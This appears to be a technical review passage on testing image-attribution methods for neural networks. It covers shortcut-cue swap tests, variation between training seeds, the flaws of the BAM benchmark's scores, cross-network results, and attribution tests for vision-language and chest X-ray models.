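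Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built a whole experiment on swaps. In their training pictures, several features match the label perfectly. For example, every picture in one class might show a small red square, and every picture in another a large blue ellipse. The test pictures contain all the combinations. With K features that each have L possible values, a network's score for feature j is

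$$\mathrm{acc}_j(f)=\frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K}\Pr\big[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K})=i_j\big]$$

where X is a picture whose features have the values i₁ to i_K. The score is the share of test pictures, with every combination equally common, for which the network gives the answer that feature j points to. A network that uses only colour scores 1 for colour and 1/L for every other feature.

The researchers trained three kinds of network on simple shapes: a plain feedforward network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer. All three scored nearly 100% for colour. The ResNet also relied somewhat on scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the set of matching features, the networks relied on scale. All the features predicted the label equally well, so no one could have identified these preferences from the training data or from the accuracy on matching pictures.

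On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these features explained all of the networks' accuracy on matching pictures, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks were also using an unlabelled feature. Removing the known features one at a time might not have revealed this.

The evenly split Waterbirds test set that *Just Train Twice* describes already works as a swap test. A tester can compare a duck on a lake with a duck in a bamboo forest, and neither kind of picture is entirely new to the network.

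Swap tests can also reveal the effects of a network's training history. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes networks trained on images in which a texture predicts the label. If the texture was highly predictive early in training, the networks were very accurate on images where it matched the object but often failed when it conflicted with the object or was suppressed. Making the texture less predictive early on reduced the networks' reliance on it, but later training on images with a predictive texture could quickly undo the benefit. The feature ranking may therefore differ between two networks even if their last round of training used the same data, so testers should repeat the checks after every round of fine-tuning.

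### Training the same network again

Yang and Kim's verification figures come from one training run per network. A run with a different seed would produce a somewhat different network, which might rely on different features.

Ordinary accuracy varies little between seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 94.42% for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, though some pairs of runs differed by more than one percentage point. For networks trained to convergence, this variation was about what independent mistakes on individual test pictures would produce, so a run with higher accuracy is not necessarily a better network.

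Networks can differ more in the features they rely on than in their accuracy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) proposes checking for this by retraining a network several times, changing only something minor such as the seed, and confirming that the runs are about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Researchers then compare the runs on stress tests, including sets of matched inputs that differ in one respect. If the results differ between runs, the training data and procedure don't determine the behaviour being tested. If the results match, the behaviour may still vary in runs nobody tried, so the test can miss variation. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) summarizes that work as showing that networks with similar accuracy on familiar data vary widely on unfamiliar data.

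Results seem to vary most between training runs when a network can classify the training pictures correctly using either feature. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), networks trained normally on Waterbirds scored 64.9 ± 1.5% on their worst combination of bird and background when the two matched in 95% of the training pictures, and 46.4 ± 6.9% when they matched in all of them. If the ± figures describe variation between runs, as they usually do, the variation was more than four times as large when every picture matched. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports a similar pattern over five runs for Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the worst-performing group. Its worst-group accuracy was 82.2% with a spread of 1.6 when the training data included mismatched pictures,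 and 27.6% with a spread of 3.8 when they didn't.

Even when several features predict the label equally well, training runs don't always rank them differently. Scimeca and colleagues trained each of their networks ten times from different starting weights, on data where every feature predicted the label perfectly, and the order of the features stayed the same. Colour may be so much easier to learn than shape that chance rarely affects the ranking, as Hermann and colleagues' work on availability would suggest.

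For BAM, this suggests that seeds matter little in the comparison between f_o and f_s, because each network has only one feature that predicts its labels. Seeds could matter more in the graded models, where the dog is optional. However, the six networks with k from 0.1 to 0.6 have very similar drops. If k makes no difference in that range, they can be treated as six runs of the same experiment, which suggests that seeds have little effect there too. Repeated runs on the same dataset would be a better test, because these six networks were trained on slightly different datasets.

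Networks trained with different seeds may give the same answers but have different saliency maps. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that for any two-class classifier there is another that gives the same answers but has almost any chosen gradients. Two networks could therefore agree on every answer in a removal test and still have completely different gradient maps. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) found that explanations differed between networks of the same design after changes to the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random). The paper found this with both gradient-based and perturbation-based methods, and attributes the differences to the networks rather than the methods.

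Averages over regions may be more stable than individual maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides pictures into a grid, ranks the regions by importance and correlates the rankings from different networks. These correlations changed little between seeds for two common kinds of network. This supports comparisons like BAM's, which average an object's importance over many pictures.

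Five training runs of each kind of network are a reasonable minimum for comparing the two. If the labels made no difference, the chance that all five object models would rely on the object more than all five scene models is 1 in 252, compared with 1 in 20 for three runs of each. All the runs should use the same test pictures, so that differences between pictures don't add to the differences between runs. More runs can't make up for a small test set, because if a hundred pictures of bamboo forests happen to be unusually easy to recognise, they will be easy in every run.

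### When a check fails

A failed check doesn't always mean that the ranking is wrong, because a removal test can miss a feature that the network uses as a backup. From k = 0.7 onwards, removing the dog has no effect on accuracy, but the network may have learned to use either the dog or the bamboo. To check, the tester can blur the scenery until accuracy starts to fall and then remove the dog again. If removing the dog now changes accuracy, the network can use it, and the claim that the dog doesn't matter at high k is wrong, at least for pictures with blurred scenery.

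If neighbouring levels are indistinguishable, the simplest solution is to merge them. BAM's ten levels can be merged into two, one with the six lowest values of k and the other with the four highest. This reduces the number of network pairs with an implied order from 45 to 24, and the test shouldn't penalise an attribution method for how it orders the other 21.

Retraining makes sense when a finer ranking is worth the cost. What to change depends on the reason for the failure:

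- If the networks can identify the scene without the dog, label reassignment or blurred scenery will make the dog more necessary.
- If the result depends on which class receives dogs next, the tester can train several series with the classes in different orders and average them.
- If the intervals are too wide, she needs more test pictures, and possibly fewer levels that are further apart, such as k = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0.
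- If the runs disagree, she needs more of them, or training data with enough conflicting pictures to settle which feature the network uses.

She could also keep the existing networks and rank them by their measured drops instead of by k. This is legitimate because the drop is a property of each network. But the largest measured drop is usually partly due to luck, so she should measure the drops again on new pictures and use only the differences that remain. The ranking would also depend entirely on the removal test, which has trouble with backup features. If she discards runs that fail, she should report how many.

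BAM's figures support the claim that putting back the scenery an object covers usually raises the scene model's confidence. They don't establish that the object influences the model less than that scenery does. A tester can still compare the object with the scenery for methods whose positive values mean support for the answer, preferably only on pictures where she has measured the rise herself. She should leave this comparison out for methods that measure influence in either direction.

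## Scoring interpretability tools against the known ranking

Once a tester has confirmed that a ranking holds, she can check whether an attribution method reproduces it. If the method produces a saliency map, she first needs to combine the map's pixel values into a single number for the whole dog.

Yang and Kim scale each map so that its values run from 0 to 1, then average the values inside the object's outline:

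$$g_c(f,x)=\frac{\sum_i I_{c,i}\,e_i(f,x)}{\sum_i I_{c,i}}$$

Here e_i is the scaled value of pixel i, and I_{c,i} is 1 if the pixel is inside region c and 0 otherwise. G_c(f, X) is the average of g_c over the pictures that the network classifies correctly, so that the network's mistakes don't count against the attribution method. TCAV produces no map, so its own score serves as G_c.

Yang and Kim score differences in importance rather than using the simplest test, which would take a scene classifier trained with an object in every picture and prefer the method with the lowest G_c for the objects. A method that gave every pixel a value of 0 would win that test. Methods also work on different scales, so an average of 0.1 from one and 0.3 from another may mean the same thing.

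### BAM's three scores

The model contrast score compares two networks on the same pictures:

$$\mathrm{MCS}=G_c(f_1,X)-G_c(f_2,X)$$

The object should matter more to f₁ than to f₂. Suppose a dog covers four pixels, whose scaled values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for the object classifier f_o and 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for the scene classifier f_s. The averages are 0.75 and 0.20, so the score for this picture is the difference, 0.55. A method that outputs only zeros scores 0. Yang and Kim also compute the score for the graded models, comparing each with the model trained on dogs in every scene (k = 1.0).

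The input dependence rate uses only the scene classifier. It is the share of pictures in which a region has less importance with the object in it than with the original scenery:

$$\mathrm{IDR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[g_c(f_s,x_n^{\text{with}})<g_c(f_s,x_n^{\text{without}})\big]$$

The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the averages with and without the object are 0.20 and 0.35 in one picture, 0.25 and 0.30 in a second, 0.10 and 0.45 in a third, and 0.40 and 0.30 in a fourth, the rate is 75%, because the average is lower with the object in three of the four pictures.

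For the input independence rate, Yang and Kim create a patch that looks like a dog but hardly affects the network. They start from the pixels of a real dog and adjust them by gradient descent to find a change δ that minimises

$$\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_2-\eta_1\lVert\delta\rVert_2+\mathcal{R}$$

The first term keeps the logits close to their original values. The second prevents the patch from disappearing, and the third keeps the pixel values valid and the changes inside the dog's outline. In one example, the patch changed the logits by 0.2, while the logit vector had a norm of 31.9.

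The rate is the share of pictures in which adding the patch changes the region's average importance by less than 10%. For example, a picture counts if the average goes from 0.40 to 0.43, a change of 7.5%. Yang and Kim chose the threshold by eye, because they could clearly see larger changes in some of the maps. The rate doesn't require BAM's pictures or models, so testers can use it on any network whose gradients they can compute.

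### How the methods did

| Method | Model contrast | Input dependence | Input independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Highest | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Grad-CAM | Close second | Top two | Top two |
| SmoothGrad | Third | Below the top two | Below the top two |
| Plain gradient | Low | Top two | Top two |
| Guided Backpropagation | Low | Below the top two | Highlights the patch |

TCAV and Grad-CAM also followed the graded accuracy drops most closely. The other methods' results changed much less between the graded models. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed, and the dog's edges stayed visible in them at every k.

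Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, including Integrated Gradients, gave the functionless patch much more importance than the scenery in over 80% of pictures. Yang and Kim suggest that such methods are vulnerable because they multiply by the input image, where the patch is easy to see.

The ranking of the methods depends on the score. SmoothGrad does better than the plain gradient on model contrast but worse on the other two scores. Yang and Kim recommend choosing a method by the score that matters most for the application.

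### What uninformative maps would score

Domeniconi and colleagues tested common evaluation scores with maps that contain no information. A map of zeros gets the best possible result on Complexity, a score that improves as a map highlights less. A map of ones gets the best result on Average Drop, which measures how much confidence the network loses when only the highlighted areas remain. They also tried a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1, which stays the same when its values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, this map scored about as well as real attribution methods on Average Drop and on a composite score called ADCC.

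BAM's formulas give the following results for three uninformative maps:

| Map | Model contrast | Input dependence | Input independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 0% | Undefined (0 divided by 0) |
| 0.5 almost everywhere | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Random value for each pixel | About 0 | About 50% | Nearly 100% |

Random noise passes the third test because averaging cancels it out. In a region of 1,000 pixels with random values between 0 and 1, the average usually changes by only 2 or 3% from one map to the next. A high input independence rate is therefore meaningless unless the method also does well on another score. The noise in the plain gradient's maps may have helped it on this test, but can't explain its good result on input dependence.

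### Problems with individual scores

The last two scores have further problems. Yang and Kim describe 1 − IDR (input dependence rate) as a false positive rate, but putting the scenery back raised the scene model's confidence for only 79.5% of the pictures it had classified correctly. A method that followed these changes exactly would have an IDR of about 80%, and the remaining 20% would not be errors.

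The input independence rate assumes that a patch has no function if it leaves the logits unchanged. But one half of the patch might add 5 to the "bedroom" logit while the other half subtracts 5. The network would be responding to both halves, and a map that highlighted the first would be correct. The optimisation doesn't rule out such patches, because it only constrains the total effect.

Using a percentage also penalizes methods that start from low values more heavily. A rise from 0.02 to 0.03 fails even if nobody could see it, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.54 passes. A large fall in importance also fails, although it isn't a false positive. Counting only rises above a fixed, visible amount would fit Yang and Kim's purpose better.

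### Scaling, signs and averages

Scaling each map from 0 to 1 can hide a difference between two networks. Here are some invented values for a plain gradient map:

| Network | Average on the dog before scaling | Highest value in the map | Average after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_o | 2.0 | 10 | 0.2 |
| f_s | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The dog's value is 20 times as high for f_o, but the model contrast score is 0. Leaving out the scaling isn't a good general solution, because multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes its gradients ten times as large without changing its predictions. Integrated Gradients is easier to handle because its values add up to the difference between the model's scores for the picture and for the baseline. A tester can therefore apply it to the model's confidence and compare the unscaled values.

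Scaling also doesn't make model contrast scores comparable between methods. A noisy map often has a few very bright pixels, so scaling pushes the rest towards 0. Suppose the dog's average falls from 0.10 for f_o to 0.02 for f_s on such a map, and from 0.80 to 0.20 on a smooth Grad-CAM map. The noisy method shows a fivefold difference and Grad-CAM a fourfold one, but their scores are 0.08 and 0.60. This may partly explain Grad-CAM's lead. TCAV's score counts how often a step towards "dog" raises the class score, so it isn't an average of pixel values at all. It would be fairer to count the pictures in which the dog gets more importance for f_o than for f_s, at least for the methods that produce maps.

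Yang and Kim keep only the positive values in a map because they are looking for false positives. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the absolute value of every pixel before scaling. If a dog lowers the scene classifier's confidence, Integrated Gradients may give it large negative values. Keeping only positive values then removes the dog from the map, while taking absolute values may make it the brightest part. Testers should report which rule they used, and preferably the results of both.

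Averaging over the object also hides which part of it a map highlights. A map that highlights the dog's face can have the same average as one that highlights a rim of grass left around the dog by careless cutting. The average leaves out any importance that spills outside the object's outline, which favors blurry maps.

Other scores favour coarse maps more directly. In the pointing game, a method scores a hit if the brightest pixel of its map is on the object. LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same value, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie for brightest. A widely used software package counts a hit if any of these tied pixels is on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that choosing one of them at random removed most of the advantage of LIME and a similar version of SHAP.

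Yang and Kim summarise the graded results by correlating each method's model contrast scores with the accuracy drops. Because the drops form two levels, a method whose scores also formed two levels, split at the same place, would have a correlation of 0.97, while a method whose scores fell evenly with k, as Yang and Kim originally intended, would have only 0.87. The correlation also doesn't depend on the size of the changes, so a method could do well even if the dog's importance hardly varied.

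### Counting pairs in the right order

A tester can avoid the problem of scale by using only the order of the values. Pairwise rank agreement does this for the features of a single model. It is the share of feature pairs that an explanation puts in the same order as the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{PRA}=\frac{\text{number of pairs in the right order}}{d(d-1)/2}$$

where d is the number of features. Suppose that the correct order for a scene classifier is bed, window, dog, and a method gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. It is right about bed and window and about bed and dog, but wrong about window and dog, so the agreement is 2/3.

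This measure requires a correct ranking of features within one model. That ranking is easy to get for a simple formula with known weights, but BAM doesn't provide one for the bed, the window and the dog, because its comparisons keep the feature fixed and change the network or the picture.

The same idea works with pairs of networks. BAM's accuracy drops support an order for 24 pairs of graded models, each with one model from the upper level and one from the lower. A tester can count the pairs in which a method gives the dog more importance in the upper-level model. Guessing would get half of the pairs right on average. Since all 24 pairs come from the same ten networks, one unusual network can affect several pairs. A gap in importance of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 0.5, so the tester should also report the average gap.

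Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who extended the rendered bird experiments to silhouettes and tables, object that BAM compares models instead of measuring how well a method explains one of them. This is a limitation because a method that gives the dog 0.9 for f_o and 0.6 for f_s has a positive contrast, even though 0.6 may greatly overstate the dog's importance to the scene classifier. Correcting this would require an absolute value for the dog's importance, which BAM does not claim to provide.

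### Sixteen benchmarks without an agreed winner

The 2026 review by Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart compares BAM with fifteen other proposals for testing attribution methods on images. It classifies them by seven properties:

| Property | Options | BAM |
|---|---|---|
| Type of visual element | Simple figures, complex figures, real-world images | Complex figures |
| Position | Random, predefined | Random |
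| Background | Uniform, composite, none | Composite |
| Source of the right answer | Presence of an element, importance set in advance, removal of parts | Classified inconsistently |
| Form of the right answer | Yes or no for each pixel, relative ranking, specific values | Relative ranking |
| Usable with other datasets | Yes, no | No |
| Measure | Overlap with a region, statistical agreement, similarity of distributions, comparison | Comparison |

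(The review's text says that BAM sets the importance in advance, but its table puts BAM in the first category.)

Of the sixteen datasets, only BAM ranks features by relative importance. Twelve label each pixel as important or unimportant, and the other three give specific values or signs.

According to the review, the best attribution method varies between studies. Grad-CAM did well in BAM, SHAP did best on Zhou and colleagues' manipulated bird photographs, and Integrated Gradients had the highest average among the general-purpose methods on the rendered birds. The review attributes this variation to differences in models, datasets and other choices.

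Some of the disagreement between benchmarks probably arises because they reward different things. Thirteen of the sixteen measure how well a map overlaps with a region. If the object always determines the answer, a method that outlines the object regardless of the network can do well on overlap, but its model contrast score would be close to zero. Both results would be accurate, so the disagreement doesn't mean that one of the benchmarks is faulty.

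The studies also test different methods. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients each appear in eleven of them, but TCAV appears only in BAM, so none of the other studies can confirm its good result. The review also suggests that some methods may be unreliable because they never come first, but this is weak evidence against a method that only one or two studies have tested.

### From pasted dogs to ordinary photographs

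Yang and Kim acknowledge that a method that does well on BAM won't necessarily give correct attributions on natural images. They argue that BAM is an easier test, and that a method that fails it is likely to fail harder ones.

A method's failure on these datasets is the strongest evidence that it will fail on other images when the fault lies in the method itself. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed between networks that relied on the dog to different degrees. Yang and Kim compare this with earlier research in which some methods gave visually identical maps after researchers randomised the network's weights. A method whose maps depend so little on the network can't be trusted to explain it on any kind of image.

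A failure is weaker evidence against a method when it depends on something unusual about the test. BAM's difference between f_o and f_s is much larger than most differences people want to detect, but its pasted objects have sharp borders. A method that is sensitive to edges might do better on ordinary photographs, where objects blend into their surroundings. A simple test can also exaggerate a fault. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT made much larger errors on a hand-built network than on networks trained for the same task.

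Passing BAM may also depend on the size of the objects, which are large enough for even a blurry map to locate. A pass is therefore weak evidence that Grad-CAM would find a small date stamp in the corner of an X-ray.

Gevaert and colleagues ran other attribution metrics on eight datasets and found that results on one dataset didn't necessarily hold on another, so they recommend benchmarking for each use case. They left BAM out of their comparison because its scores depend on a specific dataset. However, most of the metrics they used instead delete or insert pixels, which produces unfamiliar images.

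Mosaics are a possible compromise. The five proposals that the review considers usable with other datasets combine images in fixed positions. Typically, a tester joins four of her own photographs into a grid, uses the tool to explain the network's score for the class of one photograph, and measures how much of the importance falls on that photograph. The network doesn't need retraining, but the grid is still an unusual input for it. The other photographs may also contain evidence for the class, such as water when the class is "boat".

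### Networks other than ResNet-50

Yang and Kim tested only ResNet-50s. Nishankar and colleagues show how much the choice of network can matter. They tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects. One measure was the pointing game, with a box around the object as the target. Another was the share of the map's importance inside the object's exact outline. Some of the results were:

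| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EfficientViT-B2 | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Pointing game, SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Pointing game, plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Share inside outline, Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Share inside outline, SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Share inside outline, plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

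ViT-B/16 is a standard vision transformer, and EfficientViT-B2 is a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation. In the pointing game, Grad-CAM did very well on ViT-B/16 but worse than a random map on EfficientViT-B2. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the way EfficientViT mixes information from the whole image, which leaves less contrast between locations in its final layer.

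They also ranked the methods on each network by pointing game score and compared the rankings across networks. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was only 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation between the ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 rankings was 0.17.

The results also depended on the measure. A method can get a perfect score in the pointing game without tracing the object, because the boxes cover about 59% of the picture on average. When Nishankar and colleagues used the exact outline, VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

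These results are strong evidence that the maps behave differently across networks, but they don't show which maps are correct. The object's outline is the right target only if the network relies on the object, and classifiers also use backgrounds. The networks also range in size from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the type of attention may not explain all the differences.

*HiLRP* (2026), a paper on explaining vision transformers, notes that datasets with known answers still mainly cover convolutional networks, although the rendered birds have also been used with a standard vision transformer. BAM would be straightforward to extend to vision transformers because the argument about its two sets of labels doesn't depend on the network's design. A tester could train two EfficientViTs on the composites, confirm that they rely on the intended features, and check whether Grad-CAM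 still has a high model contrast score.

### Models that combine images and text

Some vision-language models, like CLIP, measure how well an image and a text match, while others write answers. Many tests of attribution on models that write answers still use deletion and insertion. *Saliency-R1* (2026) uses them with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses them with Qwen3-VL-8B. Both tests therefore have the problem of unfamiliar inputs, and neither has a ranking known in advance.

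Researchers have adapted the mosaic test for CLIP and similar models. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) uses grids of pictures, such as a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, with text that names some of them. An ordinary saliency map can highlight the banana and the cat, but it can't show which word goes with which picture. The paper therefore tests explanations that assign a number to each pair of image region and word. An explanation's score is the share of the total that falls on correct pairs. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) applies this test to CLIP and two newer models, SigLIP-2 and MetaCLIP-2, and gives 0.25 as the score for a random method.

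Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, establish which part of a picture matters by editing it. They start with X-rays on which experts have drawn boxes around findings, and ask a model whether a particular finding is present. They keep an example only if it passes three checks:

1. The model answers correctly.
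2. Its answer changes when an image generator removes the finding from the box.
3. Its answer stays the same when the generator edits the area outside the box.

This left 3,940 examples for six models, including both immediate answers and answers with written reasoning. Xiong and colleagues convert each saliency map into a box and divide the area it shares with the experts' box by the total area the two cover. These are some of the results for immediate answers, as percentages, on the three sources of X-rays:

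| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39 | 8 | 23 |
| Grad-CAM | 34 | 9 | 20 |
| Occlusion | 22 | 14 | 21 |
| Integrated Gradients | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| MedFocus | 54 | 15 | 33 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that none of the 11 existing methods they tested is consistently faithful. Gradient-weighted attention had the best result of these methods on ImaGenome, but that result is even less impressive than it looks because its boxes probably covered most of the X-ray. Its boxes contained nearly 100% of the experts' boxes in all three sources, but on VinDr-CXR only about 8% of their area was inside the experts' boxes.

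Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, hides one anatomical region at a time, such as the left lung, and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. It chooses from regions defined in ImaGenome, which may help explain its large lead on that dataset. On VinDr-CXR, it is only about one point ahead of occlusion, which hides small patches one at a time.

The checks don't show that the model uses everything in the box, so a map that highlights only the part the model uses could get a low score.

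A tester could adapt BAM to these models by asking two questions about the same picture, as CLEVR-XAI does with its rendered scenes. She would show the model a dog pasted into a bedroom, ask which animal is in the picture and then which room it shows, and check that the dog gets more importance for the animal question. However, the model has learned from ordinary photographs, in which dogs and bedrooms may appear together, so she would first need removal and swap tests to confirm that the answers depend on the intended features.
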